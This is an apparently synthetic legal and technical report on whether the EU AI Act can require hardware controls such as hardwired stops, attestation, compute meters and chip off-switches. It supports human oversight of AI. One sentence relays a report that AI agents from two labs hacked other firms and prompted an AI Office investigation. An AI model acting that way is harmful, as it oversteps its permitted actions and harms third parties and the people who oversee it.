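# Hardware-Level Controls under the EU AI Act: Can They Be Made Legally Required?

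## What the AI Act regulates, and what it means for hardware to be legally required

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Like EU law on toys or lifts, it sets requirements that a product must meet before it goes on sale, and the company selling the product must be able to show that it meets them. A hardware-level control is a safeguard that works through a physical device or circuit, so changing ordinary software does not remove it. Examples include a hardwired stop on a robot, a chip that lets an outsider verify what software it runs, and an AI accelerator (a chip designed for the calculations behind AI models) that measures how much computation it performs.

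No article of the AI Act prescribes a hardware-level control, but several of the Act's duties could lead to one in a particular case, through a technical standard, a lack of workable alternatives or an order to a single company. A general rule that AI chips must have built-in controls would need new legislation.

Interest in hardware controls comes partly from the nature of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Compute is detectable because a large training run needs a physical site that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and quantifiable because engineers can count floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a calculation. For now, regulators rely on the counts that developers report, and Ansari notes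 that neither the EU, the US nor the UK has set up an independent technical check on them. The other reason for interest in hardware is that people can bypass or remove software safeguards. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which amends the AI Act, bans systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and its recital 12 treats circumvention of a provider's safeguards as something to foresee and correct. The argument from compute applies only to the largest models. For a surgical robot, the reason to require a physical stop is that it should still work after the software has failed or someone has altered it.

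### Whom and what the Act covers

An EU regulation binds companies directly in every member state, without a national law to implement it. Under the amended text, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), most duties fall on the provider. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the Union market or into service under its own name. It need not charge money or be based in the Union, so a Californian laboratory that offers a model there is a provider too. A deployer, such as a hospital that runs a diagnostic tool, uses an AI system under its own authority for anything beyond personal, non-professional purposes. Providers make most design choices, so an argument that the Act requires some piece of hardware will usually be about a provider's duties.

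The Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, or to systems and models that exist solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. This last exemption complicates efforts to govern training through chips, because a first training run happens before there is a product.

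The point is already in dispute. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption excludes such testing from the Act. But Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to read the duty as applying once a company has a model on the market, and then also covering how the company developed it. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the question.

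The AI Act imposes few requirements on AI systems in general. Its design requirements, on matters such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, apply to high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

The Annex I route starts from a list of EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body). Software that sets the dose on an infusion pump is a likely example. The Digital Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), software that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically count if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in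 Section A of the annex, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Only a few of its articles apply to those in Section B, such as cars, trains and, since July 2026, machinery, and the substantive requirements have to come through each sector's own law.

Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk according to their use in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A program that ranks job applicants is one example. A provider can avoid the high-risk classification by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption is never available if the system profiles people. Most Annex III systems are software running on servers, with no attached machine that could be fitted with a physical stop.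 The exception is critical infrastructure, where the entry covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Otherwise, physical controls are best suited to Annex I products.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of such a model must prepare documentation for authorities and for the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate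 systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The cybersecurity duty is the only one of these that mentions physical equipment.

### When the duties start

| Group | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026) |
| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
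| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The Digital Omnibus postponed the dates for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards that providers would rely on were late. As of December 2026, the Act's design requirements for high-risk systems are therefore not yet binding. If they require a hardware control in a medical device, that requirement will not apply until 2028.

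Even then, much of the equipment in use will fall outside the requirements. A high-risk system that was on the market before the requirements start to apply to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model, as long as at least one unit was lawfully on the market before that date and the design stays the same. The exemption may not last long for software that companies rewrite every few months, but it could cover the whole of a physical device's ten-year production run. Adding a new safety circuit might itself be the design change that ends the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception, with the 2030 date in the table.

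The duties on providers of general-purpose models started in 2025. The Commission has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only since 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

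### Four meanings of "required"

Whether the Act requires a piece of hardware depends on what "requires" means, and there are four candidates.

Hardware is most clearly required by law when a provision specifies the device itself, which is an *express requirement*. An example would be a clause obliging every surgical robot to have a hardwired stop. The manufacturer could not use an alternative, however good. The AI Act is rarely this specific. Article 50(2), one of its more specific provisions, obliges providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, but lets them choose the technique, as long as it is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible.

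A device can also become the *presumed means* of meeting a duty because a recognised standard describes it. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Suppose a standard for hospital robots specified a stop circuit independent of the software. A manufacturer could leave out the circuit and still sell its robot, but it would have to prove by other evidence that the robot meets the Act. Because that can be slow and expensive, many manufacturers would build the circuit.

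Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus confirms that codes of practice for general-purpose models give no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on them to demonstrate compliance. A provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

Other duties state a result and leave the method open. If only one method achieves the result, that method is the *only adequate means*, and the duty amounts to a requirement to use it. For example, Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk. Suppose a developer runs such a model on rented servers and has good reason to fear that the server operator will copy it. Suppose also that only a trusted execution environment would prevent this. A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that keeps code and data isolated from the rest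 of the machine and from its operator. The cybersecurity duty would then require that developer to use this hardware, though Article 55 does not state such a requirement.

The argument that the AI Act requires hardware controls is fragile, though it appeals to their advocates, because it depends on the factual claim that nothing else works. One adequate software alternative defeats it, even if hardware would work better. But whether the Act requires a hardware control can change without any change in the law. Article 8 measures high-risk systems against the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a device considered exotic in 2026 could be ordinary good practice by the time the requirements apply, and leaving it out would then be harder to defend.

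Finally, an authority can impose a control on one company by *individual order*. Under the new Article 75c(3), when the AI Office finds that an operator of an AI system under its supervision is breaking the Act, it orders that operator to take the necessary measures within a reasonable period. The Office might, for example, order a company to fit a physical cut-off to the servers that run an AI agent, if it could show that compliance depended on one. The operator can also offer commitments, which the Office can make binding, so a company could become legally bound to use a hardware control that it proposed itself. Separate powers apply to providers of general-purpose models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists requests for information, access to models for evaluation, corrective or risk-mitigation measures, and fines. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern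 mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman who added in September that in extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order may influence the company's competitors, but it legally binds only the company that receives it.

### How EU courts read the text

Judges have considerable room to interpret words such as "adequate", and the Court of Justice is the final authority on EU law. According to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Interpretation of EU Law*, the Court relies mainly on a provision's wording, its place in the wider system of rules, and its purpose, and seldom on drafting history.

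In its ordinary meaning, the phrase "physical infrastructure of the model" plainly covers buildings and servers, and arguably the chips inside the servers. The phrase appears in a duty about cybersecurity, and that context supports requiring devices that prevent theft more than devices that measure computation for a regulator. The Act's purpose supports both sides of the argument, because Article 1 aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and also at a well-functioning internal market and support for innovation.

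Courts can also rely on a law's purpose only up to a point. VATupdate (2023) reports a tax case in which the Court agreed that the provisions distorted competition and violated fiscal neutrality, but still applied them as written because context and aims cannot deprive clear and precise wording of all effectiveness. An advocate of hardware controls can therefore use the Act's protective purpose to interpret an open-ended term, but not to read a device requirement into an article that plainly leaves the means to the provider.

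Recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and give the reasons for it, have no binding force. The Court held in the Nilsson case in 1998 that nobody can rely on them to depart from the articles, but they can help interpret an article that is unclear. Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus, on sexual images, lists safeguards that providers "could" use, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, output filters and abuse detection. A provider could cite the list as evidence that legislators thought such measures could be adequate, but a regulator could not fine a provider merely for omitting one of them. The list is mild evidence against a hardware requirement, since everything on it is software or procedure. However, the recital explains only one prohibition, and the word "could" does not rule out hardware measures.

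## How hardware-level controls work and how ready they are

Engineering partly determines whether a hardware control is the only adequate means of meeting a duty, or part of the state of the art. A control cannot be the only adequate means if nobody can build it or if it does not achieve what the duty requires. Controls in a finished device, such as a robot or an infusion pump, are mostly old, cheap and well understood. Controls in an AI accelerator or a data centre range from products on sale to designs that nobody has built.

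### Controls in the finished device

A hardwired stop cuts power to a machine's moving parts when someone presses a button or a sensor, such as a door switch, sends a signal. In a common design, the motor gets power only while an electrical circuit through the button stays closed. Pressing the button opens the circuit, which releases a relay and cuts power to the motor. A broken wire in the circuit also stops the machine. No software sits between the button and the relay, so the AI model cannot override the stop. The AI Act mentions a "stop" button, and EU machinery law already requires emergency stops.

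The stop does nothing until somebody presses the button or a sensor trips, and cutting power is not always safe. A robot arm may drop its load unless a brake holds it, and a patient on a ventilator needs the machine to keep running. Designers of such devices have to choose a safe state, which may mean handing over to a simpler controller. The equivalent for software on a server is a switch that cuts power to the rack, which would stop the copies of a model on that rack but not any copies running elsewhere.

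A watchdog timer is a counter with its own clock that guards against software freezes. The device's software has to reset it at regular intervals, perhaps every tenth of a second. If the software hangs and misses a reset, the counter reaches zero and the watchdog restarts the processor or triggers the stop circuit. The watchdog detects only whether the software is still responding on time. If an infusion pump's AI model calculates a tenfold overdose but the software keeps resetting the counter on schedule, the watchdog will not intervene.

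Secure boot checks software before it runs. It depends on a hardware root of trust, a circuit that holds keys fixed at manufacture. When the device powers on, the processor first runs a small program in read-only memory. That program computes a hash of the next piece of software (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) and uses it to check the manufacturer's signature. If the signature is valid, the next program starts and checks the one after it. If not, the device does not start or loads a recovery version. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) describes how the same checks can cover the AI model as well as the operating system, so a device such as a pump could block a modified model from loading.

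Secure boot is already common. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of the iPhone, where on-chip mechanisms keep out unauthorised applications. But secure boot shows only that software is genuine, so a device will load a dangerous model if the manufacturer has signed it.

A protected log records what a device did in a form that nobody can change without detection. Entries can include commands, sensor readings, the model version and any human override. The device adds the time and a hash of the previous entry to each new entry, then signs it with a key held in hardware. Changing one entry therefore breaks the chain of hashes after it, and a hardware counter can reveal whether someone has deleted the latest entries. An investigator can then show that the record is unedited, but it may still be incomplete or wrong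 if the software never reported an event or a sensor gave a false reading.

Manufacturers can buy the parts for all four controls today, but they still have to fit them to a product by choosing the safe state, the watchdog's time limit and the events worth recording. They can do this without understanding how the AI model reaches its outputs, which is a large part of the controls' appeal.

### Trusted execution and remote attestation

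A trusted execution environment runs a model in isolation from the server's operator. A company first sends in encrypted code, data and model weights (the numbers that training produces). Before releasing the decryption key, it uses remote attestation to check the machine. The hardware computes a hash of the software loaded at launch and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If the hash matches the one the company expects, the company releases the decryption key and the model runs. The environment returns the model's answers and a signed report that a regulator could also check.

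For an AI model, the protection has to cover the accelerators as well as the main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a server with eight B200 GPUs, which are NVIDIA accelerators for data centres. The system encrypts the link between the main processor and the GPUs, the commands that start each calculation, and the traffic between GPUs.

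The tests ran the same workloads on the same server with the protection on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Training slowed by 13% for a model with 41 billion parameters and by 11% for one of a different design with about 43 billion. The arithmetic ran as fast as before. In training, the extra time was spent encrypting the data sent between GPUs.

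On a single GPU, serving software without the necessary changes lost 35 to 39% of its throughput, while a modified version lost less than 1%. A company that tested the technology with off-the-shelf software could therefore report, in good faith, a loss many times larger than necessary. An authority deciding whether a control reduces performance too much would have to ask how the company had set it up.

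In April 2026, Ansari rated the attestation of AI workloads as a research problem, partly because confidential computing did not yet work across multiple GPUs. These results make that reason outdated. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also reports experiments on a protected server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, and traces the slowdowns to the encrypted data path. NVIDIA has since extended confidential computing to a whole rack. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one trusted execution environment, and NVIDIA lists the platform's chips as in full production.

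But frontier training runs use thousands of GPUs spread across many racks. On the server that Asad and Grunseid tested, the protected mode blocked the fast route by which GPUs in different servers normally exchange data, so the data had to go through the main processors instead. They expect a newer security protocol for connecting devices to restore the direct route, and NVIDIA includes that protocol in the Vera Rubin rack. However, they did not measure traffic between servers, and they assumed the system was secure. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but their paired comparison is a sound way to measure performance overhead.

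An attestation report can identify the exact version of a program running on a server, but a regulator still has to find out what that version does. On NVIDIA's system, the company itself supplies the reference values for genuine hardware and firmware, so anyone relying on the report also relies on NVIDIA. The report covers only the machines included in the check.

Attestation is well suited to some narrower uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using it to show that the model an evaluator tests is the one a company deploys. This would not require the evaluator to see the weights or the company to see the test questions. Official guidance on the underlying technology is still being developed. In May 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft report on confidential computing in the cloud, *Hardware-Enabled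 Security* (2026), for comment.

### Compute metering

A compute meter converts signals of a chip's activity into a count of operations. Some of the necessary parts already exist. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much of a chip's arithmetic capacity is in use, based on the chip's clock frequency and a counter on NVIDIA GPUs that records how busy the matrix-calculation units are. It does this across a production fleet without changing customers' software.

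Operators can therefore measure how much computation they have done. A regulator that distrusts the operator can't rely on these counters as easily, because engineers designed them for debugging and performance work. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering and the weakest against a dishonest operator. The stronger alternatives, neither of which exists as a product, are to build many small counting circuits into the chip or to put a separate supervising processor next to it.

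A meter on a single chip could not show whether a model had crossed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. An accelerator performing 10^15 operations a second, a realistic order of magnitude, would need 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years, to reach the threshold alone. Ten thousand such chips would need about 12 days. Somebody has to add up the counts from all the chips involved, without counting anything twice, and leave out the work those chips did for other purposes. A raw count does not show whether a chip was training a new model or answering users' questions.

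Cloud companies also hold much of this information in their billing records, which show what kind of chips a customer used and for how long. Multiplying chip-hours by chip speed gives a rough estimate of total computation with no new hardware. Ansari rates this method as currently deployable, but it misses developers that own their data centres and runs that a developer splits between providers. Where the records are good, they weaken any argument that only an on-chip meter would be adequate.

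Another approach would monitor the cables rather than the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing passive splitters on a cluster's optical fibres and using separate equipment to keep time-stamped hashes of the traffic. A verifier could later use these hashes to check whether the data a company discloses matches what passed through the cable. The proposal is still conceptual, but its components are established or easy to assemble from commercial hardware, and a realistic demonstration would need only a single server or rack.

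### Location verification

Location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its own key, and the server times the round trip. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. Replies to several landmarks narrow the location to the area where their circles overlap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite positioning would not be an adequate substitute, because people can fake the signals and the signals often fail to penetrate data centre walls.

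The method can confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but a late reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because network congestion also delays replies. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies already time signals this way to check where they store data, but it is hard to know whether a reply is authentic. The usual solution is a key stored on the chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* instead proposes recognising each GPU by small physical differences, and in small-scale tests this method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy.

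*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1,000,000 to set up and maintain for several years. Ansari notes that this estimate assumed a network of several dozen landmarks. A later IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, assumes 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, which is still small compared with the price of the chips. Transformer also mentions a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 chips and an IAPS estimate that a systematic roll-out could take as little as six months. Sceptics reply that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years, but the six-month figure assumes that a firmware update is enough.

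The idea comes from export control, where legislators have taken it up. It is less useful under the AI Act, which applies to a model on the Union market wherever its developer trained it.

### Time-limited operating licences

An operating licence makes a chip stop or slow down unless someone renews its permission to run. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Thousands of small "security blocks" would sit throughout the chip, each in charge of a simple but essential function such as adding numbers or routing data. A block would work in five steps:

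1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever grants licences.
3. The licensing body signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and, if it is valid, increases the allowance.
5. Every authorised operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working.

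The chip is off by default because an "off" signal can't reliably reach an offline chip in an unknown location. The random number prevents anyone from using a licence twice. With 128 bits, the chance that a new number matches one from 36 trillion earlier licences is about 1 in 10^25.

The blocks would take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100. Petrie takes this as roughly their share of the chip's area. Newer chips have more transistors. NVIDIA lists 208 billion for Blackwell and 336 billion for Rubin, so the blocks' share would fall to about 0.2% and 0.1%.

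Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block would barely be enough once designers add protective circuitry like that in smartcards. But even if each block needed ten times as many, the total would still be 5% of the transistors in an H100 and little more than 1% of those in a Rubin chip. Designing and testing the chip, and running a licensing service that must not fail, will probably cost more. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that a network outage does not shut down a data centre.

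A simpler version would put the licence check in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) lists what this needs, including a unique identity for each device and memory that records which licences the chip has used. It also notes that owners could stockpile licences, so before issuing more, a regulator might want proof that owners had used the old ones. Ansari describes a similar scheme from RAND, a US research institute, in which a GPU without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. RAND compares it with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that restricts access to processor features.

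A licence controls whether a chip runs but does not show what the chip computes. It also gives great power to whoever holds the signing key. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, because many states would not accept another country being able to switch off their chips.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal combines several of these functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-resistant enclosure that holds an accelerator, its memory and a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, which can also read parts of the accelerator's internal state. It produces signed and encrypted statements for an outside party, for example about the dataset or amount of computation used in a training run. Its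 firmware could also enforce rules, such as limiting which other chips the accelerator may exchange data with.

Regulators could change the rules later without replacing the hardware, which makes the design attractive while future requirements are unknown. They could also receive a single verified answer, such as "this run stayed below the threshold", without seeing the developer's code or data. But the guarantee processor can report only on chips that have one, and only on properties that someone can define precisely enough to program. It could check a cap on operations, for example, but not a ban on "unacceptable risk".

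The engineering is unfinished. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists requirements for the guarantee processor, including a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and enough speed to keep up with its calculations. Ansari notes that it is still unclear how passing all traffic through a second chip would affect performance. *Technical Options* suggests FIPS 140-3, a standard for hardware that stores cryptographic keys, as a possible model for certification.

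### Readiness and lead times

Ansari has compiled 20 mechanisms for governing AI through compute: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Each has one or more of four ratings based on technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (an idea) to 9 (a system in use).

| Rating | Readiness level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | A working prototype or production system exists | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection |
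| Near-term | 4–6 | Engineering work remains, but no fundamental research | Software location checks, chip registries, attestation with commercial products |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, embedded off-switches, guarantee processors |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to a product | Built-in limits on networking between chips, training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

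The ratings come from a review of work published from 2022 to 2026. Ansari rated each mechanism by its most advanced publicly known state and, where sources disagreed, used the more cautious assessment. This method is reasonable, but it depends on what companies choose to publish, and the ratings date quickly. For example, the rating for confidential computing now needs to be split in two. Products already on sale can attest the software on one server or rack, but doing so for an entire training run, when the operator wants to cheat, is still at the research stage.

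The deployable mechanisms in the top row are records, power-supply meters and inspectors, none of which requires a new circuit in an AI chip. A regulator that wants better information about compute in 2027 can use these. *Hardware-Level Governance* and a newer taxonomy, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), both concentrate on technical feasibility, and the latter expressly excludes legal and commercial obstacles. A high rating therefore means only that engineers could build a control, not that anyone has the legal power to require it.

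For the mechanisms still in development, the standard estimate, from CNAS, is that leading chip companies could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Ansari, drawing on the same research, adds four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. The total is five and a half to eight years, so work that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, long after the AI Act's last main deadline for high-risk products in August 2028.

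The CNAS figure dates from January 2024 and is an informed guess about work that no company had undertaken. There may be quicker routes. CNAS expected chip makers could introduce an early form of operating licence through firmware updates. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one kind of guarantee processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology, because inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras straight away.

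### Tamper evidence and tamper-proofing

No known design can guarantee that a hardware control will withstand an owner with physical possession of the device, specialist skills and enough time and money. A tamper-proof device would prevent interference, while a tamper-evident one retains a lasting trace of it that an inspector can find.

Tamper evidence may be enough for a regulator because a regulator can punish the tampering it finds. A company with customers and assets in the Union has much to lose if an inspector finds a broken seal or a chip that does not match its records. CNAS considers that tamper evidence may be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Ansari reaches a similar view by separating commercial firms, well-funded private groups and states. For firms and private groups, the control needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance. States can do more,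 but even they would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one at a time, and inspections can be designed to detect the attempt. Ansari compares this with nuclear inspections, which aim to discover a violation in time to respond.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that inspectors check for tampering by testing a random sample of finished devices instead of every one. If inspectors test a proportion *p* of all devices, and someone has tampered with *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testing one device in a thousand therefore gives a 63% chance of detecting tampering if 1,000 devices were altered, 95% if 3,000 were, and less than 10% if 100 were.

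Sampling therefore works best against large-scale cheating. It suits compute metering, since hiding a very large training run would mean tampering with many chips. It is much less useful for protecting model weights, because one compromised device may be enough to lose a model, and finding the evidence later does not undo the loss. The same problem applies to a stop button on a surgical robot, because inspectors may not discover that someone had disabled it until after an accident.

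The table gives the state of each control in December 2026, with Ansari's ratings updated for the newer products and studies.

| Control | Function | Readiness | Who would have to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired stop | Cuts power or motion without relying on software | In ordinary use | Device manufacturer |
| Watchdog timer | Restarts or stops a device whose software has frozen | In ordinary use | Device manufacturer, often with a timer already in the processor |
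| Secure boot | Blocks software that the manufacturer did not sign | In ordinary use | Chip maker for the root of trust; device manufacturer for the signed software |
| Protected log | Reveals later changes to a device's records | Parts available; each product needs its own design | Device manufacturer |
| Trusted execution environment with remote attestation | Shields models and data from the operator and identifies the software running | On sale for servers and 72-GPU racks; research for whole training runs | Chip maker, with the data centre operator and model developer configuring it |
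| Compute metering with existing counters | Estimates computation where the operator cooperates | In use | Data centre operator |
| Tamper-resistant compute metering | Counts computation even if the operator is dishonest | Research | Chip maker |
| Location verification | Sets a maximum distance between a chip and a known server | Near-term; demonstrated on H100 chips | Chip maker for the firmware; regulator or contractor for the landmark servers |
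| Time-limited operating licence | Stops or slows a chip without current permission | Early firmware versions possible soon; embedded off-switches still research | Chip maker, plus a body to issue licences |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Verifies claims about a chip's work and can enforce rules | Research; a retrofitted version might take under two years | Chip and server makers, plus a body to certify the design |

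## High-risk systems: risk management, human oversight and logs

The AI Act comes closest to requiring hardware controls in Articles 8 to 14, which cover how providers of high-risk systems reduce risk, what human supervisors must be able to do, and which events the systems must record. A worked example helps show how much hardware these articles require.

A company sells an AI controller for unstaffed water-pumping stations. The controller reads pressure and flow sensors, predicts the town's demand and sets the speed of the pumps. It also keeps the pressure in the drinking-water main below the level at which the pipe could burst. An operator in a distant control room can click "stop" on a screen, which sends the controller a command to slow the pumps. But if the controller's software freezes, it can't respond to the command, and the pumps keep running at their last speed.

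The company could solve this with a separate physical cut-off, such as a relay in the pumps' circuit with its own signal line to the control room. The relay would work even if the controller failed. Does the Act require the company to supply such a cut-off?

### Whether the controller is high-risk at all

Annex III covers AI systems used as safety components in the supply of water. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on essential services. The draft lists an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk, so a controller that keeps the pressure within safe limits should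 qualify too. A tool that only reduces the pumps' electricity bill would not. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that a system that otherwise qualifies falls outside the entry if its user lacks the critical designation.

A physical safeguard can change an AI system's classification, but does not settle it. Under paragraph 186 of the draft, the assessment should consider whether a redundant or backup system could prevent the harm. Suppose the water main has a mechanical relief valve, and a pressure switch that trips the pumps without any software. A frozen AI controller would then disrupt the service but would not burst the pipe, so the provider could argue that the controller is not a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page similarly excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines because the existing safety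 systems continue to work independently. Yet the same page classes a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, even though it calls the system an additional safeguard "comparable to an emergency button".

A company that already has independent physical protection may not have to comply with Articles 8 to 14, while a company without it does. This gives providers and water companies a reason to install physical safeguards that the Act does not require. An operator's button would probably not have the same effect as an automatic switch, because under paragraph 70 of the draft, human involvement does not change a system's classification.

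Courts may also read the Act more broadly than the Commission does. Article 3(14) defines a safety component to include one whose failure endangers people or property, even if protecting them is not its purpose. The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) reports that the draft guidelines apply this part of the definition to regulated products, so calling a component a "performance optimiser" will not exclude it if a realistic failure creates a physical hazard. The draft's chapter on infrastructure concentrates on protective functions instead. Commission guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, and these were still a draft, open for comment until 23 July (European Commission, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026).

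They also cover only classification. In May, Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that the Commission would supplement them with guidelines on compliance. Without those, the best guides to Articles 8 to 14 are their text and the academic commentary. The rest of the example assumes that the controller is high-risk.

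### Reducing risk "as far as technically feasible"

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them, take account of experience with systems in use, and adopt suitable measures. Software freezes are common enough that engineers invented the watchdog timer to deal with them, so the pump company would struggle to argue that a freeze was unforeseeable.

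Article 9(5) requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development, then to add controls, where appropriate, for the risks it cannot eliminate, and to provide information and any necessary training. A warning in the manual therefore cannot replace a design change that would have removed the danger. Fitting a relay to a pump circuit is clearly feasible, so on this wording alone the case for a cut-off looks strong.

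Other parts of the article soften the duty. The remaining risk has to be "acceptable", not zero, and Article 9(4) refers to an "appropriate balance" in choosing measures. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the article through ALARP, a safety engineering principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this interpretation, a provider would have to keep reducing risk until the cost of the next measure was grossly disproportionate to the safety it added.

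Teichmann's interpretation fits Article 9 as a whole better than a literal one, although the Act does not use the term ALARP and "technically feasible" does not refer to cost. Taken literally, Article 9(5) would require a second relay as a backup for the first, then a third, since each is feasible. In the pumping station, the two interpretations lead to the same result because a relay costs very little compared with a burst main, but they would lead to different results for expensive hardware.

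Neither interpretation makes the relay compulsory, because Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the risk but does not specify how. Most modern pumps run from a variable-speed drive, an electronic unit that controls the motor. If the drive is set to slow the pumps automatically when it loses contact with the controller, the company has dealt with the freeze through a setting instead of a relay.

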